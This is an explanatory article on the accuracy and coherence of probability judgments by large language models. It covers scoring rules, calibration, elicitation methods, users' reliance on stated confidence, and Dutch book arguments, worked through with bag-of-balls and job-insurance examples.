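# Can the probability judgments of large language models be trusted? Accuracy of single estimates and coherence across related events

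## What do accuracy and coherence mean for a probability judgment?

A large language model is a computer program, built from large amounts of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. People sometimes ask these programs how likely it is that an employer will cut jobs, that a symptom points to a disease, or that a share price will fall. If the model answers with a number from 0 to 1, or an equivalent percentage, that number is a probability judgment.

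A probability judgment can be inaccurate or incoherent. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) illustrates both errors with the weather. A 10% estimate for the chance of rain in London in December is inaccurate, and anyone who knows London can see that it is far too low. If a model gives rain *and* snow a higher probability than rain, its answers are incoherent. You can recognize this error without knowing anything about London, because no single set of probabilities could contain both answers.

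For example, a bag holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, and someone shakes it and takes one out. The true probability of red is 0.70, and the true probability of the complement, "not red", is 0.30. Two language models estimate both probabilities from an incomplete description of the bag. Model A gives 0.71 for red and 0.32 for not red. Both estimates are accurate to within 0.02, but together they are incoherent because they add up to 1.03, and the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1. Model B gives 0.20 and 0.80, which are coherent but far from the true values.

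### Probability as a degree of belief

The bag example is unusual because it has a true probability. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter argues that most things don't have one. He makes exceptions for dice, shuffled cards, lottery balls and a few natural processes such as genetic inheritance. You can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but no instrument can check a 70% chance of rain, because you can only observe whether it rains.

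On this view, the 70% expresses a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a classic way to make this precise, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone whose degree of belief in red is 0.70 prices the ticket at 70 cents. We can treat a language model's numbers as prices whether or not it believes anything in this sense.

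A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.70 for red and the ball turns out blue. We can't tell from this whether the forecaster was wrong, because even a bag in which 70% of the balls are red produces another colour on about three draws in ten.

More draws help, and they reveal large errors sooner than small ones. Suppose we draw ten times, putting the ball back each time, and seven draws come out red. If Model B's 0.20 were right, seven or more reds would turn up less than once in a thousand such attempts, so ten draws are already strong evidence against it. Telling Model A's 0.71 from the true 0.70 with any confidence would take more than 8,000 draws. But the events people ask about, such as a particular election or a particular patient's illness, tend to happen only once, so we can't check a judgment about them by repetition. Philosophers who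 tried to define probability as observed frequency ran into the same trouble, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of the single case. Under that definition, a coin that someone tosses once and then melts down had a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The practical solution is to collect a forecaster's judgments on many different events and score them together.

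### Scoring accuracy

The most common score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For Model A's 0.71 on red, the two possible scores are:

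Red: (0.71 − 1)² = 0.0841

Not red: (0.71 − 0)² = 0.5041

Red comes up 70% of the time, so over many draws Model A averages 0.7 × 0.0841 + 0.3 × 0.5041, or 0.2101. Model B's 0.20 averages 0.46. That is worse than answering 0.5 to everything, which always earns 0.25. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the one in use here.)

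The true probability, 0.70, averages 0.21, and no other fixed answer does better. This is a general fact. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term comes from the unpredictability of the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 0.70 therefore expects the best score by reporting 0.70. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

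Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the score is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, an honest forecast of 0.70 for red averages 0.42, while a forecast of certainty averages 0.30. The forecaster therefore gets a better, lower score by exaggerating. Brier had this kind of problem in mind when he complained that the older systems tempted forecasters to hedge or to play the system. He wrote that under his own score, a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

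Because of the term *p*(1 − *p*), Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who study how to check forecasts, warns in its online guide that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good score without any real skill. If a disease strikes one person in a hundred, a forecaster who answers 0.01 for everybody scores about 0.01 without knowing anything about any individual. A score of 0.05 would therefore be poor for the rare disease, even though 0.21 is the best score a forecaster can expect for the bag of balls.

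A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. It is usually measured by the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

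A forecaster can be good at discrimination but poor at calibration. Brier's paper includes 85 real forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time; when they gave 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their probabilities were far too high. Rescaling the probabilities could correct this without affecting discrimination, because the forecasts would stay in the same order.

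The opposite failure, good calibration without the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is harder to repair. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) describe a model that, for example, answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and reports 60% confidence on every one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. They add that calibration always depends on the set of questions as well as the model. A model can be calibrated over a whole test but badly overconfident on one topic, if underconfidence on other topics offsets it.

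### What coherence requires

Coherence, unlike accuracy, depends on how estimates relate to one another, and on nothing else. A set of estimates is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them.

Three axioms, set out by the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in 1933, define a probability distribution. No probability is negative. The probability that one of the possible outcomes happens is 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. The other rules of probability follow from these axioms, including some that are easy to test on a model.

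The probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to one, because exactly one of them happens. Model A's probabilities for red and not red miss that sum by 0.03. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to the same claim lacking it. Software that acts on any probability above 0.5 would then accept or reject the claim depending on how the question is phrased.

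To illustrate the other rules, suppose the balls also differ in size. Of the 50 large balls, 45 are red, and of the 50 small balls, 25 are red, so the total is still 70. The probability that a ball is both large and red is 0.45. It cannot exceed 0.70, the probability that a ball is red, because every large red ball is also a red ball. In general, a conjunction, "A and B", is never more likely than A or than B. People break this rule when, in a famous example, they are given a sketch of a woman named Linda who fits the stereotype of a feminist. Most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. According to Imannezhad and colleagues, psychologists have reproduced this effect repeatedly, even with wording meant to prevent it.

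The remaining rule concerns cases. If you know how likely red is among the large balls (0.9) and among the small ones (0.5), and how likely each size is (0.5), then the probability of red is fixed:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The probability of an event is the sum of its probabilities in the separate cases, each weighted by how likely that case is. For example, a model might estimate a 20% chance of a recession, and a worker's chance of losing their job at 30% in a recession and 5% otherwise. Together, these estimates imply a 10% overall chance of job loss. If the model answers 25% when asked for that chance directly, at least one of its estimates must change for them to be coherent.

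Each of these rules provides a consistency check, a test of one logical relation. A set of estimates can pass several checks and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.70 for red and 0.30 for not red, 0.50 for large and 0.50 for small, and 0.10 for large and red. Each complementary pair sums to one, and the conjunction is less likely than either of its parts. But no bag of balls could match all these estimates. If 70 balls in 100 are red and only 10 of those are large, the other 60 red balls must be small, but there are only 50 small balls.

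Checking all the estimates together catches this. Size and colour divide the balls into four kinds: large red, large other, small red and small other. These finest outcomes are the atoms of the set of events. The estimates are coherent exactly when you can give each atom a probability, none below zero and all summing to one, such that every estimate equals the total probability of the atoms in its event. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test models this way by calculating how much a gambler could be sure to win by betting against all of a model's estimates together. Their measure of incoherence can only stay level or rise as they add questions, so a model that is coherent over one set of events may turn out to be incoherent when they add another question.

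We can check coherence without waiting for the outcome, so we can find fault with Model A before anyone reaches into the bag. But coherence alone guarantees very little. Li and colleagues ask about texts that each fall under exactly one of three labels. They point out that a system could answer 1/3 whenever it is asked whether a given label applies and 2/3 whenever it is asked whether that label does not apply. Its answers would pass every check they run but give no information about any of the texts.

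### Getting a number out of a language model

Researchers can obtain a probability, such as the 0.71 above, from a language model in several ways. They call the choice of method, together with the wording and context of the question, elicitation.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. A probability that the model writes in its reply, such as "71%", is called a verbalized probability. Some researchers request the number along with the answer. Matta and colleagues let the model answer first, then ask in a follow-up how likely the answer is to be correct.

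Another way is to read the number off before the model writes anything. A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. If the question ends with "Answer yes or no", a researcher with access to those probabilities can look up the one for "yes". Other words usually get some of the probability, so Li and colleagues divide the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the token probability of "yes" is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

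One can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and count how often the answers agree. Matta and colleagues collect sixteen answers, use a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and take the share that agree as the confidence. This sampling-based confidence needs no access to the model's internals, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it takes about ten times as much computation as a verbalized number. It is also coarse, since sixteen answers can only yield multiples of one sixteenth.

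Verbalized probabilities, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers do not necessarily measure the same thing. A verbalized probability is informative only if the model can report on its own uncertainty. Agreement is informative only if the model's answers vary where its knowledge is shaky, which seems doubtful for the bag of balls. A model that gives red a probability of 0.70 might well answer "red" all sixteen times, because red is the better guess each time. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies comparing verbalized and token probabilities have reached different conclusions about which is better.

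Much of this research also concerns a different kind of question from the ones about jobs and share prices. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for example, compares the three methods, along with hedging words such as "probably", on multiple-choice questions that already have answers. The number in that paper is the model's confidence that its own answer is right, whereas a forecast is about an event that has not happened yet. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked for the probabilities of events set in 2025, and Andrews and Sarkar asked about the next few days of a share's returns.

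Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show the difference between chance and ignorance. He asks someone for the probability that it will land heads, and they say "50–50". Then he flips it, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate before repeating "50–50", because the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance of the result. A factual question is like the covered coin because its answer is already fixed, and the model either has that answer or doesn't.

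This distinction changes what counts as a good score. A confidence of 0.70 is the best anyone can do on a draw from the bag, but on a factual question it leaves room for improvement, because a model that knew more could reach a confidence of 1 and a Brier score of 0. The distinction also explains why Andrews and Sarkar use returns from mid-August 2025 onward, after the release of the model they study most closely. A model whose training text contained the outcome would be recalling a fact rather than forecasting. The rules of coherence are the same for both kinds of question. A model's confidences in all the rival answers to a factual question have to sum to one, just as its probabilities for red and not red do.

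## Why do the stakes rise when people take a model's numbers as advice?

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. One in five uses them for medical advice, and 38% of those with jobs use them for tasks at work. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults.

Company data show that people ask chatbots about health, careers and money. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Users also ask it 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In about 6% of them, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations,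 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 11% personal finance. A smaller share concerned law, including high-stakes questions such as how to immigrate.

These figures count topics, so they don't show how often people ask for a probability. Someone who asks "Should I take the job?" may never see a percentage, even though a good answer depends on how likely various things are.

Many people say they follow a model's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed one of these topics said they had followed the model's advice. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. But these figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of a control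 group who had only chatted about their hobbies also said they had followed advice.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no such influence in an experiment with real money. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and discussing it first with ChatGPT or another person did not change how much they gave. But a donation depends mostly on what someone values, so an adviser has few facts to contribute. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) did find an effect on questions with right answers, where people with access to AI advice were much less likely to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to earn money for being right.

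### How people read a model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities. Readers saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the token probabilities, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

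The readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They also ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% to 78% for the models' token probabilities and 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made the readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The models in that experiment, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but readers still have to infer from fluent prose how far to trust an answer. When the wording matched the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with something like "I am not sure", readers estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right. They didn't get better at answering the questions, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to find the right one.

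Confident wording can also mislead people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, with a share of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. The model hedged more often in Japanese, but bilingual participants were also more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English.

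People disagree about what a chatbot's confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a follow-up experiment with 5,151 people, confidence indicators had only a small effect on trust, and that effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

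Other experiments also suggest that stated confidence has a modest influence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI expressed more certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with an AI, confidence did not strongly predict when they switched.

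People can also learn to discount an overconfident adviser. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked participants to judge whether an AI had correctly picked the more numerous colour in a cloud of dots, with only its stated confidence to go on. Over fifty rounds with an overconfident AI, the share of its wrong answers that participants accepted fell from 62% in the first ten rounds to 19% in the last ten. But they found out after every round whether they had judged correctly. Someone who asks a model how likely they are to lose their job gets one outcome, perhaps a year later. Discounting also works only if a stated 80% means roughly the same thing each time, and it won't if the number depends on how the user phrased the question.

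### What one number hides

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a test in which models gave their confidence in each of four rival answers to a question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but when the researchers presented each answer as the model's own, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how they measured confidence. A user who asks about only one answer might see a reassuring 80% and not know that the model would have given a rival answer 80% too.

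A user might ask about the rivals on another day, in a new conversation where the model may not have its earlier numbers to compare. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session to imitate how questions arrive in practice. Asking all the questions together removed nearly all the incoherence in the model they studied most closely, but they don't expect ordinary users to do that. Users also add stray remarks about themselves, which can make a model's answers less coherent.

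Suppose an insurance policy costs 20 and pays 100 if the user loses their job. If the probability of job loss is *p*, buying the policy gains the user 100*p* − 20 on average, so it is worth buying if *p* is above 0.20.

The user asks how likely they are to lose the job, and the model answers 0.30. Had they asked how likely they were to keep it, the model would have answered 0.85, which implies a 0.15 chance of losing it. The average gains are:

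Asked about losing the job: 100 × 0.30 − 20 = +10, so buy.

Asked about keeping the job: 100 × 0.15 − 20 = −5, so decline.

The wording of the question has determined the user's decision. Anyone who saw both answers would notice that 0.30 and 0.85 add up to 1.15, so at least one must be wrong. But the user sees only one, and neither looks odd by itself. Both answers can even be close to the truth and still lead to opposite decisions. If the true probability is 0.22, the first answer is off by 0.08, and the second, which implies a probability of 0.15, is off by 0.07.

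These numbers are invented, and not every model would make this error. Li and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5's estimates for an event and its complement add up to almost exactly one. But other relations between estimates are harder to satisfy, and many decisions depend on several estimates at once.

Suppose a second policy pays 100 only if the user loses the job and is still out of work six months later. The probability of a payout is the chance of losing the job multiplied by the chance that someone who loses it is still out of work after six months. Asked for this second chance directly, the model answers 0.50. Asked how likely such a person is to have found work by then, it answers 0.65, which implies 0.35. There are now four ways to arrive at the probability of a payout:

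| | Still out of work: 0.50 | Still out of work: 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the job: 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| Losing the job: 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.053 |

The highest result is nearly three times the lowest, even though the answers in each pair differ by at most a factor of two. If this policy costs 10, it is worth buying above a probability of 0.10, so a user would buy it based on two of the four results and decline it based on the other two. Errors can also cancel when one estimate is too high and the other too low, but a user who has seen only one version of each estimate can't tell whether that has happened.

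### Software that acts on a threshold

The insurance rule applies to any precaution. A precaution that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above *C*/*L*. Software can apply the same rule without a person reading the number. A company might pay 5 to have someone review a suspicious insurance claim and lose 50 on each false claim it misses. Its software should then send a claim for review whenever the model gives a probability above 0.10 that the claim is false.

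Li and colleagues tested two systems that could supply such probabilities: Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download. They used 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about whether a label applied to a text and the other about whether it did not. Software with a threshold of 0.5 should therefore accept exactly one statement in each pair.

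With Qwen's token probabilities, it would have rejected both in 196 of the 480 pairs. With Qwen's verbalized probabilities, both answers fell on the same side of 0.5 in only 57 pairs, and for Jev in 32. So how a developer extracts the number can matter as much as the choice of model.

An engineer usually chooses the wording once, and the software then repeats it for every case, so a company that later learns which claims were false can adjust the threshold to suit that wording. Without such records, it may never notice the problem. Li and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks for Jev ask each question in only one form, so they can't reveal a conflict between two forms. The risk grows when one part of a system asks whether a claim is true and another asks whether it is false, because the two may then take contradictory actions on the same case.

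### Compared with what?

Human advisers are incoherent too. Li and colleagues describe support theory, a psychological theory which predicts that when people judge three or more rival possibilities one at a time, their probabilities will add up to more than one. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than half of the participants changed their stated beliefs when the rewards at stake changed, although the rewards should have made no difference. But support theory also predicts that people's estimates for an event and its complement will add up to about one, so a human adviser might well avoid the mistake in the first insurance example.

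Rough numbers are also good enough for many decisions. If the first policy had cost 10, the user should have bought it whichever answer the model gave, and if it had cost 40, they should have declined it either way. The wording matters only when the price is between 15 and 30. Even then, if the true probability lies between the two answers, the wrong choice costs the user at most 15 on average. That is tolerable when the payout is 100, but with the same gap in a decision about surgery or a house, losing 15% of what is at stake could be serious.

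Even imperfect advice from a model is useful if it is better than what the person would otherwise get, which for some people may be very little. Anthropic found users who said they turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The advice is also rarely dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages in their trial to be potentially harmful.

But most people with a chatbot also have a search engine. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) report in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that chatbots were less helpful than search engines to members of the public making medical decisions, partly because the chatbots gave inconsistent information.

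A popular model also reaches far more people than any human adviser. If one broker tends to overstate the risk of losing a job, that broker's clients buy too much insurance, but a second broker may correct the mistake. If a model used by millions implies a higher risk of job loss when people ask about losing a job than when they ask about keeping one, it pushes everyone who asks about losing a job towards buying insurance. If they ask the same model again in the same words, it will probably repeat the error.

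## Can probabilities be coherent but wrong, or accurate but incoherent?

Both are possible. In the bag-of-balls example, Model A's estimates were nearly right but didn't add up, and Model B's added up but were badly wrong. Accuracy and coherence are still connected, because incoherent estimates always contain some error, and a forecaster can remove part of that error without learning anything new about the events.

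### Coherent but wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give an extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but almost certain to be wrong. The forecaster is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, and so gives a probability of 1 to any event that such a rise would make true and 0 to any other event. These answers are coherent because they all fit one probability distribution, which puts all the probability on that single outcome.

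No coherence test could catch this, because such tests don't use actual outcomes. They have to accept certainty about any logically possible outcome, since someone who knew the future would be just as certain. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using coherence tests to evaluate and train language models, but warns that a model could pass them with "terrible" beliefs.

Coherent beliefs can also do great harm. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives the example of someone who gives a 99% probability that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% that it does. These beliefs are coherent because they add up to 100%. Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa held a similar view and delayed treatment, which led to about 330,000 deaths, according to an estimate cited in the paper. Someone who gives 99.9% that HIV causes AIDS and 1% that it doesn't is incoherent,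 because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but would have supported treatment.

### Calibrated but incoherent

The forecaster that Matta and colleagues describe, who reports an average success rate on every question, is perfectly calibrated but can still be incoherent.

A forecaster can be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose someone judges three statements every day: it will rain tomorrow, it will not rain tomorrow, and the temperature will stay above freezing. The temperature stays above freezing on 80% of days, and exactly one of the two statements about rain is true each day, so on average 1.8 of the three statements are true, or 60%. A forecaster who gives every statement a probability of 0.6 is therefore calibrated, however often it rains. But the forecaster's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1.

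Constant answers are also incoherent on questions that take two steps. If the forecaster gives 0.6 to getting the first step right and 0.6 to then getting the second right, the probability of getting both right must be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but the constant forecaster answers 0.6 again.

### Betting against 0.6 and 0.6

If we treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays one dollar if it doesn't. A gambler can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20, pay out one dollar on whichever ticket wins, and keep 20 cents. A set of bets like this, which guarantees the forecaster a loss, is called a Dutch book. If the prices were 40 cents each, the gambler could buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect a dollar.

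A Dutch book can also exist when the estimates pass simple checks. The earlier estimates for the bag of balls were 0.70 for red, 0.50 for large, and 0.10 for large and red. They passed every check on pairs, but no bag could match all three. The gambler sells the model a red ticket for 70 cents and a large ticket for 50 cents, and buys a large-and-red ticket from it for 10 cents. The gambler then has $1.10 before the draw.

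| Ball drawn | Gambler pays out | Gambler collects | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, red | $2 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Large, another colour | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Small, red | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Small, another colour | $0 | $0 | $1.10 |

De Finetti proved that a Dutch book can be made against a set of estimates if and only if no probability distribution fits all of them.

It is easy to see half of the theorem, that no Dutch book exists against coherent estimates. If one distribution fits all the estimates, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then makes an average profit of zero, so it can't win in every outcome. The other half, that a Dutch book exists against *every* incoherent set of estimates, follows from an argument about accuracy.

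### Why incoherence costs accuracy

Forget the bets and add up the squared errors. If it rains, 0.6 and 0.6 earn

(0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the total is again 0.52. A forecaster who answered 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So we know before seeing tomorrow's weather that 0.5 and 0.5 will have the lower total.

We can see why by plotting the two estimates as a point on a graph, with rain on one axis and no rain on the other. A rainy day is the point (1, 0) and a dry day is (0, 1). The coherent pairs, which sum to one, form the straight line between these two points. The total squared error is the squared distance from the estimates to the point for the actual weather. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends.

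More events add more axes, but the geometry stays the same. Each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are zeros and ones, and a set of estimates is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of those points. If two points are coherent, so is every point on the straight line between them.

Call the forecaster's estimates *s*, the nearest coherent set *c*, and the actual outcome *w*. Write |*s* − *w*|² for the total squared difference between *s* and *w*, and a dot for multiplying two sets of differences event by event and adding the results. Then, by ordinary algebra,

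|*s* − *w*|² = |*c* − *w*|² + |*s* − *c*|² + 2(*s* − *c*)·(*c* − *w*).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, a small step from *c* towards *w* would bring us closer to *s*. But every point between *c* and *w* is coherent, so *c* would not have been the nearest coherent set after all. We can therefore drop that term and write

|*s* − *w*|² ≥ |*c* − *w*|² + |*s* − *c*|².

Whichever outcome occurs, the squared error of the original estimates is at least the squared error of the nearest coherent estimates plus the squared distance between the two sets. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies this inequality to language models. If a model assigns 0.6 to both an event and its complement, the nearest coherent estimates are 0.5 and 0.5. The squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which is the difference between the squared errors, 0.52 and 0.50.

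Moving to the nearest coherent estimates can also reduce the squared error by more than the squared distance moved. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecaster who gives 0.95 to one event and only 0.55 to another that must happen whenever the first does. The events could be losing a job by June and losing it by December. The nearest coherent estimates are 0.75 for both, and the squared distance to them is 0.08.

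| Outcome | Squared error of 0.95 and 0.55 | Squared error of 0.75 and 0.75 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job lost by June | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Job lost between June and December | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Job kept | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

Predd and colleagues prove that the result holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, not only squared error. For every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set scores better in every outcome, and no set scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. The nearest coherent set may differ from one rule to another, because each rule has its own measure of distance. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent set.

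The inequality also completes de Finetti's theorem. Suppose the gambler sells *s* − *c* of each event's ticket, buying instead where the difference is negative. The gambler's profit is (*s* − *c*)·(*s* − *w*), which equals |*s* − *c*|² plus (*s* − *c*)·(*c* − *w*). The last term can't be negative, as just shown, so the gambler always wins at least |*s* − *c*|². In the weather example, the gambler sells a tenth of each ticket for a sure profit of two cents. This is why *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) can treat betting losses and squared errors as equivalent ways to define coherence.

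### The total improves, but one estimate may get worse

The guarantee covers only the total squared error. If it rains, changing the estimate for rain from 0.6 to 0.5 increases its squared error from 0.16 to 0.25. The total still falls because the squared error for "no rain" falls by more, from 0.36 to 0.25.

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses a case where moving to the nearest coherent estimates changes one that was exactly right. Joshua knows that a bent coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He gives 0.2 to heads but mistakenly gives 0.2 to tails too. The nearest coherent estimates are 0.5 and 0.5, which would cut his total squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But he should keep the 0.2 for heads and change tails to 0.8.

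That better correction isn't guaranteed to improve the score. If the coin lands heads, 0.2 and 0.8 score 1.28, far worse than the 0.68 Joshua started with. But on average they score 0.32, so the correction based on what he knows about the coin lowers the score twice as much as the one based on coherence alone.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on a single number. Konek offers Joshua two options. The safe one pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the risky one loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Using 0.2 for heads, Joshua takes the risky option, which is worth 4.6 on average against 3.8 for the safe one. Using the "repaired" 0.5, he would take the safe option, because he would value it at 3.5 and the risky one at 2.5. Someone who asked a chatbot only about heads would be worse off after such a repair, even though the chatbot's estimates had become coherent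 and more accurate in total.

### How much error does incoherence prove?

When events have true probabilities, those probabilities are coherent because they all come from one distribution. A model's error is therefore at least the distance from its estimates to the nearest coherent set of probabilities.

For this purpose, measure the distance between two sets of estimates by the largest gap on any one event. The estimates 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.1 away from the nearest coherent set, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.1 or more. We can't tell which. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, the estimate for rain is perfect and the one for no rain is off by 0.2. If it is 0.4, the reverse holds, and if it is 0.5, each is off by 0.1. (Someone who doubts that rain has a true probability can read the 0.1 as the minimum distance from any coherent judgment.)

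The gambler's 20 cents came from two one-dollar tickets, so the profit was 10 cents per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the largest sure profit per unit staked, and they show that it always equals this minimum error.

The actual error can be far larger than the minimum that a Dutch book proves. The Dutch book against the bag estimates earned 10 cents on three tickets, which proves only that at least one estimate was off by at least 0.033. But 45 of the 100 balls were large and red, so the estimate of 0.10 was off by 0.35. Model B's estimates of 0.20 and 0.80 were each off by 0.50, although the minimum error for them is zero.

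### Is incoherence bad in itself?

The betting argument, which Konek traces to Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, treats a guaranteed loss as a sign of irrationality. Critics can object that people can refuse to bet, and that a chatbot answering questions about the weather has no money to lose. Defenders can reply that the loss only makes the mistake visible. Someone who prices both tickets at 60 cents values a certain dollar at $1.20, even if no bet takes place.

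In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on money. De Finetti had thought of the squared errors as practical penalties, as Konek explains, but Joyce treated such scores as measures of how well beliefs represent the world. If accuracy is what makes a belief good, incoherent beliefs are worse than they need to be, because a coherent alternative is sure to be more accurate.

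Joyce's argument depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose we add up the distances without squaring them. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain then score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains, the same as 0.5 and 0.5. No other pair does better both when it rains and when it doesn't, so this score does not penalize the incoherence. Unsquared distance isn't a proper scoring rule, because it rewards exaggeration. That is a good reason not to use it, but someone who preferred it for other reasons would not have to accept Joyce's conclusion.

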